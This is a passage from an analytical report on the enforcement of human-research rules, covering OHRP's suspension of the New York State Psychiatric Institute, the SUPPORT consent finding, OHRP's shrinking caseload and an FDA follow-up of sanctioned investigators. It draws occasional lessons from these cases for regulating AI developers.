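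OHRP did not say that withdrawal caused the suicide, and nobody could be sure from one death. But stopping antidepressants has been linked to a higher risk of suicide, and a reviewer who knew about the taper could have asked how the team would monitor that risk.

Rutherford told the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funded the trial, that tapering was standard in his clinic and that he had discussed it in his grant application to NIMH. He said his team had "inadvertently omitted" it from the protocol, so the body that had to approve the study had not read about it. NIMH's auditors reviewed the 45 available participant files and could not confirm eligibility for 41 of the participants.

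The trial team also had a clear motive for bending the entry rules. Emily Roberts, who managed the trial in its first year, said in The Transmitter's *Shake-up at top psychiatric institute following suicide in clinical trial* that the team often struggled to find people who met all the criteria. In such a study, she said, "you're going to stretch the boundaries of who is eligible".

OHRP and the FDA both described researchers exceeding the protocol, but their accounts differ somewhat. In OHRP's account, nobody had approved the taper. The FDA wrote in its warning letter *Bret R. Rutherford, M.D.* (2024) that the protocols of two studies allowed a taper for people whose antidepressants had not worked, followed by at least two weeks without medication. It listed nine people who had received the study drug before those two weeks were up. The FDA blacked out the names of the studies, so it may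 have been looking at a different trial from OHRP or at another version of the protocol.

Rutherford blamed his own insufficient oversight. He also argued that the medication-free period was mainly meant to protect the data, and an internal review found that none of the nine had been harmed. The FDA replied that breaking the rule had put both the data and the participants' safety at risk. It also objected that most of the corrective actions he listed seemed to be the institute's and not his own.

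The institute reported the suicide to OHRP in August 2021 but left out that the researchers had tapered ten participants off their medication. NIMH noticed the omission and alerted OHRP in October. The IRB never reported the death to the FDA, as the agency complained in *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024). The IRB had left that to the investigator, whose own conduct was in question.

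### From one researcher to 417 studies

At first the overseers acted only against Rutherford's work. The IRB stopped enrollment in the trial in August 2021. At the end of October, NIMH suspended three more of his studies, allowing only what participants' safety required, and by late November the IRB had suspended five in all. OHRP and NIMH then visited the institute for five days. The narrow suspensions had dealt with the known offender within about four months, and the case could have ended there if he had been the only one.

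During 2022 and 2023, the institute's audits and routine monitoring also found problems in studies run by four different investigators. The studies had enrolled people who were ineligible or whose eligibility nobody could confirm, or had left out safeguards that the IRB required. A year and a half after its visit, OHRP concluded that researchers "have been, and presently are" departing from their protocols. Some of this may reflect better detection, because the institute had only recently begun checking closely. Even so, an on-site federal investigation, new policies and a colleague's suspension had not brought the rest of the institute into compliance.

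On June 12, 2023, the institute paused all its research on people, whoever funded it, except where stopping would be against a participant's interests. The pause halted 417 studies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*, which cited The New York Times. On June 23, OHRP restricted the institute's assurance. Its order covered only HHS-supported research, so it was narrower than the pause and probably stopped very little when it took effect. The institute could have ended its own pause at any time, but after the order it needed OHRP's agreement to restart any HHS-funded study. NIH added financial pressure shortly afterwards by suspending all its grants for human research at the institute.

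The restriction came almost two years after the suicide. By then, Rutherford no longer worked at the institute and all his HHS-supported research had stopped, so the restriction affected only other people.

His own penalty came later still, in September 2024, when he agreed to stay out of federally funded research for three years and then to work under supervision for another three, according to the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2024). The Office of Research Integrity, a separate office in HHS, had found that he recklessly reported in five papers that every participant met the entry criteria. It penalized him for those false reports, not for the breaches of protocol. By then he was in private practice, according to The Transmitter's *FDA describes 'objectionable conditions' at New York State Psychiatric Institute*. A ban on federal research money would therefore have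 affected him much less than it once could have.

### Coming back in stages

OHRP asked much more of the Psychiatric Institute than it had of Hopkins. The institute had to list every affected study, commission an outside review of its whole system for protecting participants, and propose a process, also involving outside reviewers, for restarting studies. It also had to report its progress every six months.

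OHRP also paid closer attention to participants in 2023. In 2001 it had let Hopkins decide who should stay in a suspended study, and Hopkins could decide for all the patients in a trial as a group. In 2023 it wanted the institute to explain its reasons for keeping people in a study. The institute had to tell those who continued that it had judged this to be in their interests, in case they preferred to leave. It also had to tell participants whose studies had stopped why, and show how it was meeting their clinical needs. OHRP asked whether the institute had considered telling people that researchers had enrolled them against the rules.

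On October 15, 2024, OHRP set out its terms for ending the restriction. It ended the restriction on January 10, 2025, after more than 18 months, in a letter that HHS has posted. Not all the studies restarted that day. The institute was transferring them to outside IRBs, and its own IRB could resume work only after an outside compliance firm had confirmed that the members were trained and knew the rules.

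Each study then had to pass a series of checks:

- Before anyone enrolled, staff would visit the research team and compare its plans with what the IRB had approved.
- After the first participant enrolled, staff and an outside monitor would check consent and eligibility.
- After the third, an outside monitor would check everything the team had done so far.
- Six months after the first enrollment, an outside monitor would do so again.

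If the compliance firm had concerns after any of the last three checks, the investigator would have to stop enrolling at once.

The New York plan is much better designed than the one at Hopkins, where a study could resume once an IRB approved its paperwork. The central failure in New York was that researchers didn't follow their approved paperwork, so monitors would check what the team actually did, and would do so after the first participant, when a mistake could have harmed only one person. A regulator could reinstate a suspended AI developer in a similar way, by allowing a small release and having outsiders compare it with the permit before allowing a larger one. But a small release would not limit the harm in the same way if the developer could copy or leak the model during that stage, because the model could then spread beyond the release.

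### Who else paid

The exemptions protected patients who were already enrolled but did less for people who wanted to join. If a Baltimore patient's best remaining option was an experimental drug in a suspended study, the patient needed special permission from OHRP to start on it, and OHRP had said it expected such requests to be rare. The wait was short for many studies at Hopkins but lasted a year and a half or more in New York. Customers who lost access to two Anthropic models for 18 days in 2026 faced a milder form of the same problem.

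A shutdown also hurts colleagues who followed every protocol, because grants cover the salaries of many research staff, who can lose their jobs in a long suspension. An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *U.S. Watchdog Halts Studies at N.Y. Psychiatric Center After a Subject's Suicide*, wrote that the institute was laying off research staff as salary money ran short. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, but layoffs would be expected when NIH suspends every grant for research on people.

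The restriction also gave other institutions a reason not to report their own problems, because much of the evidence behind it came from audits that the institute had run or paid for and then reported. The institute had little choice, since NIH required an independent audit of all the research it funded there, but such a requirement only works once an institution is already under investigation.

The case also took up much of OHRP's time. Lisa Buchanan, who then directed its compliance division, said in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that it took "probably 60-70% of our time". In terms of the earlier formula, OHRP raised the penalty, *F*, at one institute, but its small staff had less time for every other institution in the country, which probably lowered the chance of punishment, *p*, elsewhere. The three-day suspension at Hopkins took far less of OHRP's time,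 although it too needed a year of reports and a second visit to have much effect.

### Whether it happened again in New York

In November 2024 the FDA sent a warning letter to another researcher at the institute's address, *Richard W. Foltin, Ph.D.* (2024), for sponsoring two drug studies that began before he had submitted them to the agency. Ten people had enrolled and seven had received a study drug. He had not exceeded the limits of an FDA permission, because he had none for this research. The research ran from June 2021 to June 2022, ending a year before the restriction, so it cannot show that the restriction failed. But it continued for six months after OHRP's visit, which again suggests that an investigation alone did not make everyone at that address check their permissions.

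OHRP closed its investigation on April 17, 2025, three months after lifting the restriction. In the closing letter, also posted by HHS, it credited the institute with rewriting its procedures, hiring specialists and bringing in the outside compliance firm. The institute agreed to send monthly reports until at least December 2026. OHRP intended to visit again, "resources permitting".

If the monitors have done their work, they should know better than almost anyone in American research whether investigators are following their protocols. But their reports go to the institute and its overseers, and OHRP closed the case without publishing the findings of the first reports. The public therefore does not know whether the overreach has recurred, though OHRP may.

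## A finding without a penalty, and an office that opened fewer cases

When OHRP found serious violations at Johns Hopkins and the Psychiatric Institute, it stopped research until they committed to changes. In March 2013 it found that a large trial in premature infants had violated the federal rules on consent. Many researchers and the NIH objected, and within three months OHRP had put its only demand on hold, though it did not withdraw the finding.

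The trial was the Surfactant, Positive Pressure, and Oxygenation Randomized Trial, or SUPPORT. Federal rules require consent forms to describe a study's reasonably foreseeable risks, and OHRP decided that SUPPORT's forms did not. At least 23 IRBs had reviewed the protocol and approved the forms. OHRP did not find that the researchers had gone beyond the protocol, so this was a breach of a duty rather than an overreach. The case is relevant here because it shows how an overseer can stand by a finding but end up imposing no penalty.

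### What the consent forms left out

Doctors have argued since the 1950s about how much oxygen to give premature infants. Too much can cause retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind, and too little can damage the brain or kill. When hospitals cut back on oxygen that decade, far fewer children went blind, but a 1973 analysis estimated that the change may have caused 16 deaths for each child whose sight was saved. By the time of SUPPORT, the participating hospitals kept infants' oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, between 85 and 95 percent.

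The researchers wanted to know which end of that range was better. With NIH money, they randomly assigned about 1,300 infants to a target of either 85 to 89 percent or 91 to 95 percent. Among survivors, 8.6 percent of the low-oxygen group developed severe eye disease, compared with 17.9 percent of the high-oxygen group. But 19.9 percent of the low-oxygen group died before leaving the hospital, compared with 16.2 percent of the high-oxygen group. The British and Australian trials stopped early after a pooled analysis of this trial and similar ones abroad also favored more oxygen.

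The parents had read much more reassuring consent forms. In its letter of March 7, 2013, which HHS has posted, OHRP quoted the template: because all the treatments were standard care, "there is no predictable increase in risk for your baby". The form at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), the lead site, listed less eye disease as a possible benefit of lower oxygen but did not list more eye disease as a possible risk of higher oxygen. The only risk it gave for this part of the study was that the monitor might damage the baby's skin. OHRP compared the forms from all the sites and found that none listed death as a risk and only two listed blindness, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Human Research Protections' Evaluation* (2014).

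OHRP had received a complaint by email in May 2011, after the researchers had published their results. It opened an evaluation even though no infant was still at risk, because the NIH was funding more and more trials of this design. UAB replied in August, but OHRP was too short-staffed to begin reviewing the reply until January 2012. It issued the final version of its letter 22 months after the complaint. OHRP asked UAB only for a plan to ensure that future consent forms covered the required points. It imposed no suspension and no restriction on the university's assurance.

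### The dispute over standard care

UAB had told OHRP that no trial data showed that either range was riskier. Critics of the finding added that every infant had received oxygen at a level doctors were already using. The NIH's director co-wrote an article in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that disputed the finding and OHRP's reading of the regulations. Others wrote to the journal that OHRP had gone too far. But a group of physicians and bioethicists led by Ruth Macklin called the finding "justified", and the consumer group Public Citizen thought the UAB form was even worse than OHRP's letter suggested.

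The two sides disagreed about how an infant would have been treated outside the trial. Doctors adjust oxygen to the individual infant, and some hospitals avoided the extremes of the range. If hospitals had instead spread their patients evenly across the whole range, joining the trial would have changed little. One site normally kept infants' oxygen saturation between 88 and 94 percent. OHRP (2013) calculated that an infant who joined the trial there had more than a 25 percent chance of being treated between 85 and 88 percent, a level that infants outside the trial would rarely have received.

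OHRP had a strong case about eye disease. The researchers expected more oxygen to cause more of it, and a consent form that mentions the benefit for one group but not the matching risk for the other is hard to defend. OHRP's case about death was weaker, since recent studies had not found more deaths at the lower oxygen levels. But the researchers had made survival one of their main outcomes because the question was open. The consent form for a similar trial in New Zealand warned that too little oxygen might "increase the risk the baby will not survive". OHRP wrote that it would probably not have faulted UAB over death and brain damage if its form had included such a warning.

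A better argument for leniency was that OHRP had found similar faults in the forms that all 23 IRBs approved, which suggests that the research community had misunderstood the rule or that OHRP had never made it clear. In a second letter, on June 4, 2013, OHRP acknowledged that the rule was complex to apply to such trials. It stressed that it had never questioned the ethics of the trial's design, and reaffirmed that the consent form was inadequate. But it suspended all compliance actions against UAB and promised to take none over similar trials until it had produced guidance. Hurley and Avrakotos, writing for the research-ethics association PRIM&R, called the suspension "unprecedented".

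OHRP held a public meeting that August and published draft guidance in October 2014. It closed the case on May 16, 2025, almost 12 years after the hold, with a letter that HHS has posted. In the letter, OHRP cited the draft but no final guidance, required nothing further of UAB and expressed regret for the delay. If OHRP kept its promise, researchers running similar trials elsewhere had little reason to fear enforcement on this point for more than a decade.

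The finding may still have done some good, because OHRP sent it to the other 22 institutions and the dispute made the problem widely known. Parents also sued, but a federal judge threw out the case, according to UAMS's *A Court Decision, and More Debate, About Research Risks*. It is unknown whether consent forms in later trials improved.

### The NIH's emails

A consumer advocacy group obtained emails between OHRP and the NIH about SUPPORT, and a member of Congress asked whether the NIH had interfered. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Report of OIG Review of Allegations of Interference in OHRP Compliance Determination* (2014) found that the NIH had not tried to influence the March letter. Afterwards, however, NIH officials urged OHRP to reverse the finding, and they and others in the department suggested edits to drafts of the June letter. Both sides took their arguments to senior officials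 above OHRP. Each won some of these arguments, but nobody ordered OHRP to take a particular position.

The investigators found that no rule forbade any of this. The law requires the HHS secretary to set up a process for handling violations, but it does not mention OHRP, let alone make it independent. HHS had moved this work out of the NIH in 2000, partly because an office inside a funding agency has a conflict of interest when it investigates research the agency pays for. The panel that recommended the move expected the office and the NIH to keep consulting each other. The HHS Office of Inspector General found nothing in the law that barred the secretary from ordering OHRP to reach a particular conclusion, so it had no basis for action against anyone at the NIH.

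Congress could have made OHRP organizationally independent, as it did the Office of Research Integrity, the HHS office that later penalized Bret Rutherford for false reports about his depression studies. Independence would still have allowed consultation, since even inspectors general usually show a draft to the people they are auditing. But the NIH had paid for SUPPORT and was lobbying the officials OHRP answered to.

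The NIH also had the stronger position within HHS. Its director reports to the secretary, while OHRP sits a level lower, under the assistant secretary for health. HHS sets OHRP's budget, which averaged about $6.9 million a year from 2000 and stayed roughly flat. A government that both promotes and licenses AI companies would create a similar problem if it put the licensing office under the officials who promote them.

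In its 2017 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had acted independently, partly because OHRP had reversed only one finding in 492 evaluations since 2000, after the institution supplied new information. That record is less impressive than it seems because it leaves out changes to corrective actions. In three of those cases, members of the research community pressed OHRP to reverse its decisions, and each time it kept the finding but revised the corrective action. An institution that cares more about the corrective action than the finding could be satisfied with that outcome.

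The report also found signs that the controversy had made OHRP more cautious. OHRP wanted to see the protocol and consent forms for one NIH study before anyone enrolled. It first asked its superiors for permission instead of asking the NIH directly, and by April 2017 it still did not have the documents. Some people told the investigators that OHRP might be avoiding certain policy questions for fear of another controversy like SUPPORT. The report recommended that HHS address the limits on OHRP's independence and consider asking Congress to protect that independence by law. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

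### From 40 percent to 5 percent

SUPPORT was unusual in another way, because OHRP opened a formal evaluation at all. From 2000 to 2003 it received 487 allegations of noncompliance and opened evaluations for 195 of them, or 40 percent. From 2012 to 2015 it received 456 and opened evaluations for 22, or 5 percent. The yearly figures in the 2017 report show when the change happened:

| Year received | Allegations | Evaluations opened | Share |
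|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 147 | 91 | 62% |
| 2003 | 119 | 32 | 27% |
| 2006 | 121 | 16 | 13% |
| 2009 | 135 | 5 | 4% |
| 2012 | 126 | 8 | 6% |
| 2015 | 54 | 6 | 11% |

Most of the decline came before the 2013 controversy over SUPPORT, with the share already down to 4 percent by 2009. The controversy may still have discouraged OHRP from opening more cases again. The first years were also a time of unusual scrutiny, after Jesse Gelsinger's death at Penn and the shutdowns at Duke and Hopkins.

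OHRP gave several reasons for the change. It had limited resources and wanted to spend them on evaluations that raised broad policy issues. It was settling more complaints informally, by contacting the institution. In trials with many sites, it evaluated only the lead institution and sent copies of the letter to the rest, as it had done with SUPPORT. The share of allegations that fell outside its jurisdiction also rose, from 10 percent in 2006 to 54 percent in 2015.

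Jurisdiction explains less of the fall than it might seem to. In 2006, about 109 of the 121 allegations were within OHRP's jurisdiction, and it opened evaluations for 16, or roughly 15 percent, compared with at least 62 percent in 2000. Most of that drop must have had another cause. By 2015, though, jurisdiction mattered a lot. Only about 25 of that year's 54 allegations were within it, so the six evaluations amounted to about one in four, well above the headline figure of 5 percent. OHRP's own estimates suggest that it formally investigated an even larger share of eligible allegations in the later years. In the earlier review of SUPPORT, its officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that only 5 to 10 of the 80 to 100 allegations they received each year fell within their jurisdiction. These estimates do not fit well with the figures for 2015, and nobody outside OHRP has verified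 either set.

OHRP's compliance division was short of staff. In 2017 it had four people, one of them on a temporary fellowship, to oversee more than 13,000 institutions, down from as many as eight people in the past. The staff also had to review the incident reports that institutions must send, which rose from 294 in 2000 to 1,156 in 2014. OHRP opened evaluations in response to only a few of these reports, such as those involving a participant's death.

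The harshest critic of the decline was Michael Carome, who had once run OHRP's compliance division and had moved to Public Citizen in 2011. In *Outrage of the Month*, Carome (2017) wrote that OHRP could "no longer be trusted to meaningfully enforce" the regulations. He knew the procedures very well, but he was judging his successors, and Public Citizen had taken a side in the SUPPORT dispute.

Carome accepted that resources and jurisdiction explained part of the decline. He objected most to choosing cases by whether they raised a broad policy issue. Nobody outside OHRP could know which issues qualified, and some of the worst violations, such as experimenting on people without IRB approval or consent, raise no new policy question. He was also puzzled by the talk of informal contact, because a formal evaluation already begins with a letter to the institution. He saw secrecy as the main difference.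 OHRP tells the complainant the result of a formal case, publishes its findings and allows an appeal, but in an informal case it publishes no findings and may tell the complainant nothing.

Carome was right on this point. The surgeon who performed experimental operations without IRB approval broke one of the clearest rules in human research, and OHRP dealt with it informally. The SUPPORT researchers received a public finding, even though 23 boards had approved their forms and OHRP itself found the rule hard to apply. Choosing cases for their policy interest tends to produce this result. That approach makes sense for an office whose staff described its main purpose as "educational rather than punitive", but it does little to deter someone who already knows the rule.

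### Fewer staff and more complaints

OHRP lost much of its leadership in 2025. Its director, Molly Klote, had been in the job for six months when the government dismissed her, effective July 18, in a wider purge of federal employees. Her deputy and a division director took early retirement. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that Klote doubted whether the remaining staff could take on anything new. Klote had wanted to deregulate and streamline, and was not a strong advocate of enforcement.

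One of her plans was for OHRP to audit NIH-funded research at outside institutions without waiting for an allegation, which would have raised the chance of catching violations that nobody had complained about. OHRP needed money from the NIH to do this. The NIH had agreed to pay, but only verbally, and the plan stopped when the NIH official who had made the agreement retired.

Complaints rose as the number of open cases fell. According to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, the office had between 10 and 17 active cases in every quarter from fiscal 2019 to the start of fiscal 2025. The number fell to five in the next quarter and to two in each of the two quarters after that. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), OHRP received 183 incident reports and 47 complaints about human research, and had three active cases. A year earlier, it had received 25 complaints and had 10 active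 cases.

Part of the drop came from closing old cases. HHS lists ten determination letters for 2025, including those that closed SUPPORT and the Psychiatric Institute investigation, and the last three are dated May 16. It lists four for 2024, and OHRP issued none in 2021, when it had 11 to 14 active cases. But OHRP opened few new cases to replace the ones it closed, although it was receiving more complaints.

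The office kept working, and on July 31, 2026 it closed a case at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to the complaint, researchers studying puberty in girls with autism had asked a child sensitive questions that distressed her. OHRP explained in its letter, which HHS has posted, that the IRB had approved the questions as part of the protocol but the consent form did not mention them. Like SUPPORT, this was a failure of consent rather than a departure from the protocol. OHRP made no finding of noncompliance because, before it got involved, Vanderbilt had investigated an earlier complaint, changed the form and asked participants for additional consent.

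Not penalizing an institution that has already fixed its mistake gives others a reason to fix theirs. But Vanderbilt had never reported the incident to OHRP, because its definition of a reportable problem differed from OHRP's guidance and did not cover the incident. OHRP discovered the difference only because someone complained, and Vanderbilt then changed its policy.

### What a low chance of investigation does to a penalty

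In the deterrence formula, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*, the chance of punishment times its size. When OHRP relies on a complaint to learn of a violation, *p* is the chance that someone complains, times the chance that OHRP then opens an evaluation, times the chance that the evaluation ends in a penalty.

Suppose a university enrolls ineligible patients, and the penalty would cost it $1 million. Someone complains in half of such cases, and half of all evaluations end in the penalty. If OHRP opens an evaluation for 40 percent of complaints, *p* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10, and the expected penalty is $100,000. If it opens evaluations for only 5 percent, *p* falls to 0.0125 and the expected penalty to $12,500. OHRP would then have to raise the penalty to $8 million to bring the expected penalty back to $100,000. If it instead kept the penalty at $1 million and put half of its penalties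 on hold after protests, as it did with the corrective action in SUPPORT, the expected penalty would fall to $6,250.

OHRP is much more likely to investigate a violation when a participant has died. Informal contact can also have consequences, as it did when the hospital made the surgeon withdraw a publication. Universities respond to the risk they perceive, so a compliance officer who remembers the 417 studies that stopped in New York may worry more than the figures justify, while one who has read Carome may worry less.

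None of these counts measures how much misconduct there was. Allegations averaged 123 a year from 2000 to 2015, but an allegation may be false, and participants who never learn of a violation cannot report it. OHRP has also changed what it counts as an allegation. Before 2022 it included every complaint it received, even the many that had nothing to do with human research, which is how the count reached 349 in a single quarter of fiscal 2021. The number of evaluations is an even worse measure, because it depends on what OHRP chooses to investigate. If OHRP opened no evaluations, it would issue no findings, even if there were many violations.

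The number of incident reports is especially easy to misread. Reports nearly tripled between 2000 and 2015, and OHRP thought its own guidance and training might be the reason. One institution was sending about 30 a year, which could mean that its researchers were careless or that it was unusually good at noticing mistakes. A history of relatively few reports is one reason OHRP may choose an institution for a routine evaluation, though it had no routine evaluations under way at the end of 2025.

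## What sanctioned investigators did next: the FDA's follow-up study

OHRP's counts don't show whether institutions that broke the rules broke them again, but the FDA has some evidence on whether individual researchers did. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) followed up on 90 investigators who had seriously violated the agency's rules for drug trials. Only 27 had kept running trials, and inspectors found no new serious violations among them. That is a small group from which to judge whether the FDA's letters deter violations.

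### What the FDA does after an inspection

Inspectors at a trial site check whether the researchers followed the protocol and whether their data are reliable. The FDA then classifies the inspection in one of three ways. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found no violations. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found some, but none significant enough for the agency to act on. "Official action indicated" means they found violations that significantly affect the subjects' rights, safety or welfare, or seriously compromise the data.

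An investigator in this last class gets one of three letters. The mildest, an untitled letter, covers violations not serious enough for a warning letter. A warning letter covers more significant violations by someone the FDA believes would probably comply after making specific corrections. It carries no penalty of its own. The FDA's archived web page *Bioresearch Monitoring Information System File (BMIS)* described it as "an informal advisory" that did not commit the agency to enforcement.

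The third letter is a notice that starts the process of disqualifying an investigator for repeated or deliberate violations. James Wilson received one in 2000. An investigator can ask for a hearing, but the FDA can deny the request. GAO (2009) found that cases took longer when the investigator contested them.

Under FDA's *Disqualification of a Clinical Investigator* (2012), a rule that responded to a GAO report, an investigator whom the agency disqualifies over a drug trial can no longer switch to testing medical devices. An investigator who agrees to restrictions instead of being disqualified can still receive experimental products, according to FDA's *Clinical Investigators*.

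### Ninety investigators

From October 2010 to September 2015, the FDA's drug center sent letters after 2,248 inspections, and 104 of the letters, or 4.6 percent, were for serious violations. Of these, 95 went to investigators, seven to trial sponsors, and two to people who were both.

Most of the 2,248 inspections were routine checks on data that companies had submitted to get a drug approved. According to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, the FDA normally announces these in advance, but not inspections prompted by a complaint. Yet 80 of the 104 serious letters followed inspections the FDA made because it suspected a problem. Jung and colleagues' figures imply that inspectors found serious violations in about 1 percent of the routine inspections and about 18 percent of the rest.

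The most common fault cited in letters to investigators was departing from the protocol or from the commitments they sign before a trial. These departures accounted for 73 of the 206 faults, poor record-keeping for 68, and consent problems for 16. The departures category covers both exceeding permission, such as by enrolling an ineligible patient, and neglecting a duty, such as by skipping a test the protocol requires. The journalist Charles Seife found a similar pattern in an earlier set of trials with serious inspection findings. According to Relias Media's *Study*, 74 percent of those trials had protocol violations.

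By November 2018 the FDA had established what 90 of the 95 investigators did next. It searched its own databases and the internet for signs that they were still running drug trials, and investigated further when it found none. It re-inspected all 27 who had continued.

| First letter | Investigators | Stopped running trials | Continued | Clean follow-up | Lesser violations at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
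| Untitled | 44 | 26 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Warning | 36 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Disqualification notice | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 90 | 63 | 27 | 16 | 11 |

Nine of the 11 investigators with lesser violations repeated a kind of violation that the FDA had cited in its first letter, and the other two committed new kinds. The most common violation was again departing from the protocol. Seven of the nine repeated it, five of them in the same way as before, such as by enrolling ineligible people both times. So about a quarter of those who continued were still departing from their protocols after a formal letter from the FDA. The agency judged that none of the repeat violations significantly affected the subjects' safety or the data.

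Whether the violations recurred therefore depends on which ones count. Follow-up checks found no serious violations by any of the 27 investigators, but a third of them had repeated a lesser one.

### How much the letters explain

Jung and colleagues had no comparison group of similar offenders who received no letter. The nearest substitute is everyone the drug center inspected in those five years, although this group also includes sponsors and research companies. The investigators who continued after their letters had very similar results to this group. Of their follow-up inspections, 59 percent were clean and 41 percent found lesser violations, compared with 56 percent and 39 percent of all inspections.

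The letters may explain this, since these investigators had been much worse than average. But investigators inspected at a particularly bad time will tend to look better on the next visit, even without a letter. A coordinator who made most of the mistakes may have left, or a difficult trial may have ended. Only a comparison group could show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

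The absence of new serious violations is also less surprising than it seems. About 5 percent of all inspected investigators received a serious letter. If each of the 27 had the same 5 percent chance at the follow-up, the chance that none would receive another is about 25 percent (0.95^27). Even if their true rate were 10 percent, twice the average, that chance would be about 6 percent. The study is too small to show whether these investigators had become more careful than average or only about average.

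The FDA was also classifying fewer inspections as serious during part of the follow-up period. Legal Planet's *Toxic Releases?* (2020) quotes figures from the journal *Science* showing that about 6 percent of FDA inspections ended in the most serious class under President Obama, but less than 1 percent did in President Trump's first three years. The study's follow-ups ran until late 2018, so some probably took place when almost nobody was getting a serious letter. At a rate of 1 percent, there is about a three-in-four chance that none of 27 investigators would get one.

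The FDA sent 99 warning letters over serious clinical trial violations in Obama's first three years, 36 in his last three and 12 in Trump's first three. Researchers may have started following the rules better, but Piller (2020), the journalist who produced these figures, blamed weak enforcement. For *Official inaction*, he reviewed nearly 1,600 FDA documents on clinical trials and concluded that the agency rarely imposed sanctions and often resolved cases based on claims it had not verified. An FDA spokesperson told him that the number of letters can "ebb and flow".

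Courthouse News described some of Piller's cases. In 2016 the FDA told a Texas research firm that its plan to stop overdosing trial participants with kidney problems was inadequate, and closed the case the same day. FDA inspectors also confirmed that a Minnesota hospital had tested the sedative ketamine on emergency patients without their consent, but the agency did not classify the violations as serious. The "lesser" class in the follow-up study may therefore include some troubling conduct.

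Piller also found at least 220 serious cases with no definite resolution, such as a disqualification or a letter confirming that the researcher had fixed the problems. This is hard to reconcile with Jung and colleagues' finding that the FDA re-inspected every investigator who continued. However, Piller looked at 11 years of enforcement, while Jung and colleagues looked at five years of letters from the drug center alone. The FDA may also have settled some cases internally without leaving a public record.

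Jung and colleagues work for the FDA office that sent the letters, so they were assessing their own office's results. Working there gave them access to records that an outsider would have struggled to get, and they published the repeat violations as well as the clean inspections. They cautioned that an inspection is only a "snapshot" and cannot show that an investigator kept complying afterwards.

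### Exclusion and deterrence

A sanction can prevent a repeat by excluding offenders from running trials or by deterring them from offending again. Exclusion can stop even someone for whom the gain from another violation would outweigh the expected penalty. But good behavior during exclusion is little evidence of how someone would behave if allowed back, so we can't infer much from James Wilson's clean record during his five years without permission to sponsor a trial.

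Of the 63 investigators who stopped, the FDA had disqualified only eight. Another 17 had retired or resigned, and one had died. Two had become sub-investigators, who work on trials under someone else and could still depart from a protocol. The remaining 35 gave no information about their plans, and the study does not rule out their return. Piller found at least one researcher who ran another trial after promising never to do so, with no apparent consequences.

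The letters may have pushed some investigators out of clinical trials. A drug company choosing between two doctors has a reason to prefer the one without a warning letter. Three-quarters of those who received a warning letter stopped running trials, compared with 59 percent of those who received an untitled letter. But with groups this small, a gap at least that large would appear about 16 percent of the time even if the type of letter made no difference.

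Many investigators also stop running trials without any action by the FDA. Jung and colleagues cited earlier research, "One and done", on investigators who run a single drug trial for the agency's review and never run another. Isolating the effect of the letters would require knowing how many investigators with clean inspections also stopped over the same years. If 60 percent of them did, the letters could explain only about 10 of the 70 percentage points.

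The investigators who left were also not a random selection. None of the ten who received disqualification notices continued, and two-thirds of those who did continue had received only the mildest letter, so the follow-up inspections missed the worst offenders. Of the nine who continued after a warning letter, six had repeat or new violations. This is weak evidence that harsher letters work less well, because the FDA sends them to people with worse violations and the difference could again be chance.

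The 27 investigators who stayed are more relevant to AI regulation than the 63 who left, because a company that has spent billions of dollars training models is unlikely to stop developing them after a warning letter.

The study also cannot show whether the letters deterred other researchers, who would first have to hear about them. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the FDA does not proactively disclose its inspection reports and does not usually notify the journals that published a trial. Seife found 78 publications from trials with serious violations, and only three mentioned the violations, so a doctor who reads the journals could easily miss that the FDA had sanctioned anyone.

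### What one fine did to other paper mills

Research on pollution provides better comparisons, because large American factories must report their discharges every month whether or not an inspector visits. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited two common pollutants, so a mill that discharged more than the limit had clearly exceeded its authorization. The mills reported 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

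Shimshack and Ward used a model to estimate each mill's chance of a violation in a given month from its size, past emissions, inspection history and other factors. They then compared the state's predicted violation rate with and without each fine. One fine reduced violations across the state by an average of 64 percent in the following year and 27 percent the year after.

Most of this effect came from mills that had not been fined. Adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised the first-year reduction only to 67 percent, and that extra effect was not statistically significant. Managers apparently learned almost as much from a neighbor's fine as from their own. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on any mill, which is a reason to doubt that the FDA's letters achieve much by themselves.

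The size of the fine seems to have mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by only a further 0.11 percent, so doubling a fine would cut them by roughly 7 percent.

The timing of the fines makes it less likely that violations fell only because a bad run was ending anyway. Fines came more than five months after the violation on average, while unexplained bad runs at a mill faded within about three months. Shimshack and Ward also found no sign that mills' reports changed when an inspector was present, which is evidence against mills having hidden violations after seeing a fine. A simple comparison without the model gave a similar result, with violation rates 62 percent lower in years after a fine. Still, all 24 fines came from only eight authorities.

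The result may not carry over to clinical trials. The paper mills' regulators already knew about most violations from the monthly reports but punished few of them, so a fine mainly showed that the regulators were willing to act. The FDA often doesn't know about violations. If researchers expect to go unnoticed, one visible fine would deter them much less.

### Whom to threaten

Regulators usually punish repeat offenders more harshly. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, asked whether this is the best use of a limited enforcement budget. Imposing a fine costs a regulator staff time, appeals and political trouble. Let *E* be the expected penalty for a violation, *V* the number of violations a company commits in a year and *c* the regulator's cost per dollar of expected penalty. Maintaining the threat then costs the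 regulator

*c* × *E* × *V*.

Suppose one factory violates its permit ten times a year and another once. At the same *E*, the threat against the first costs ten times as much, because the regulator has to carry it out ten times as often.

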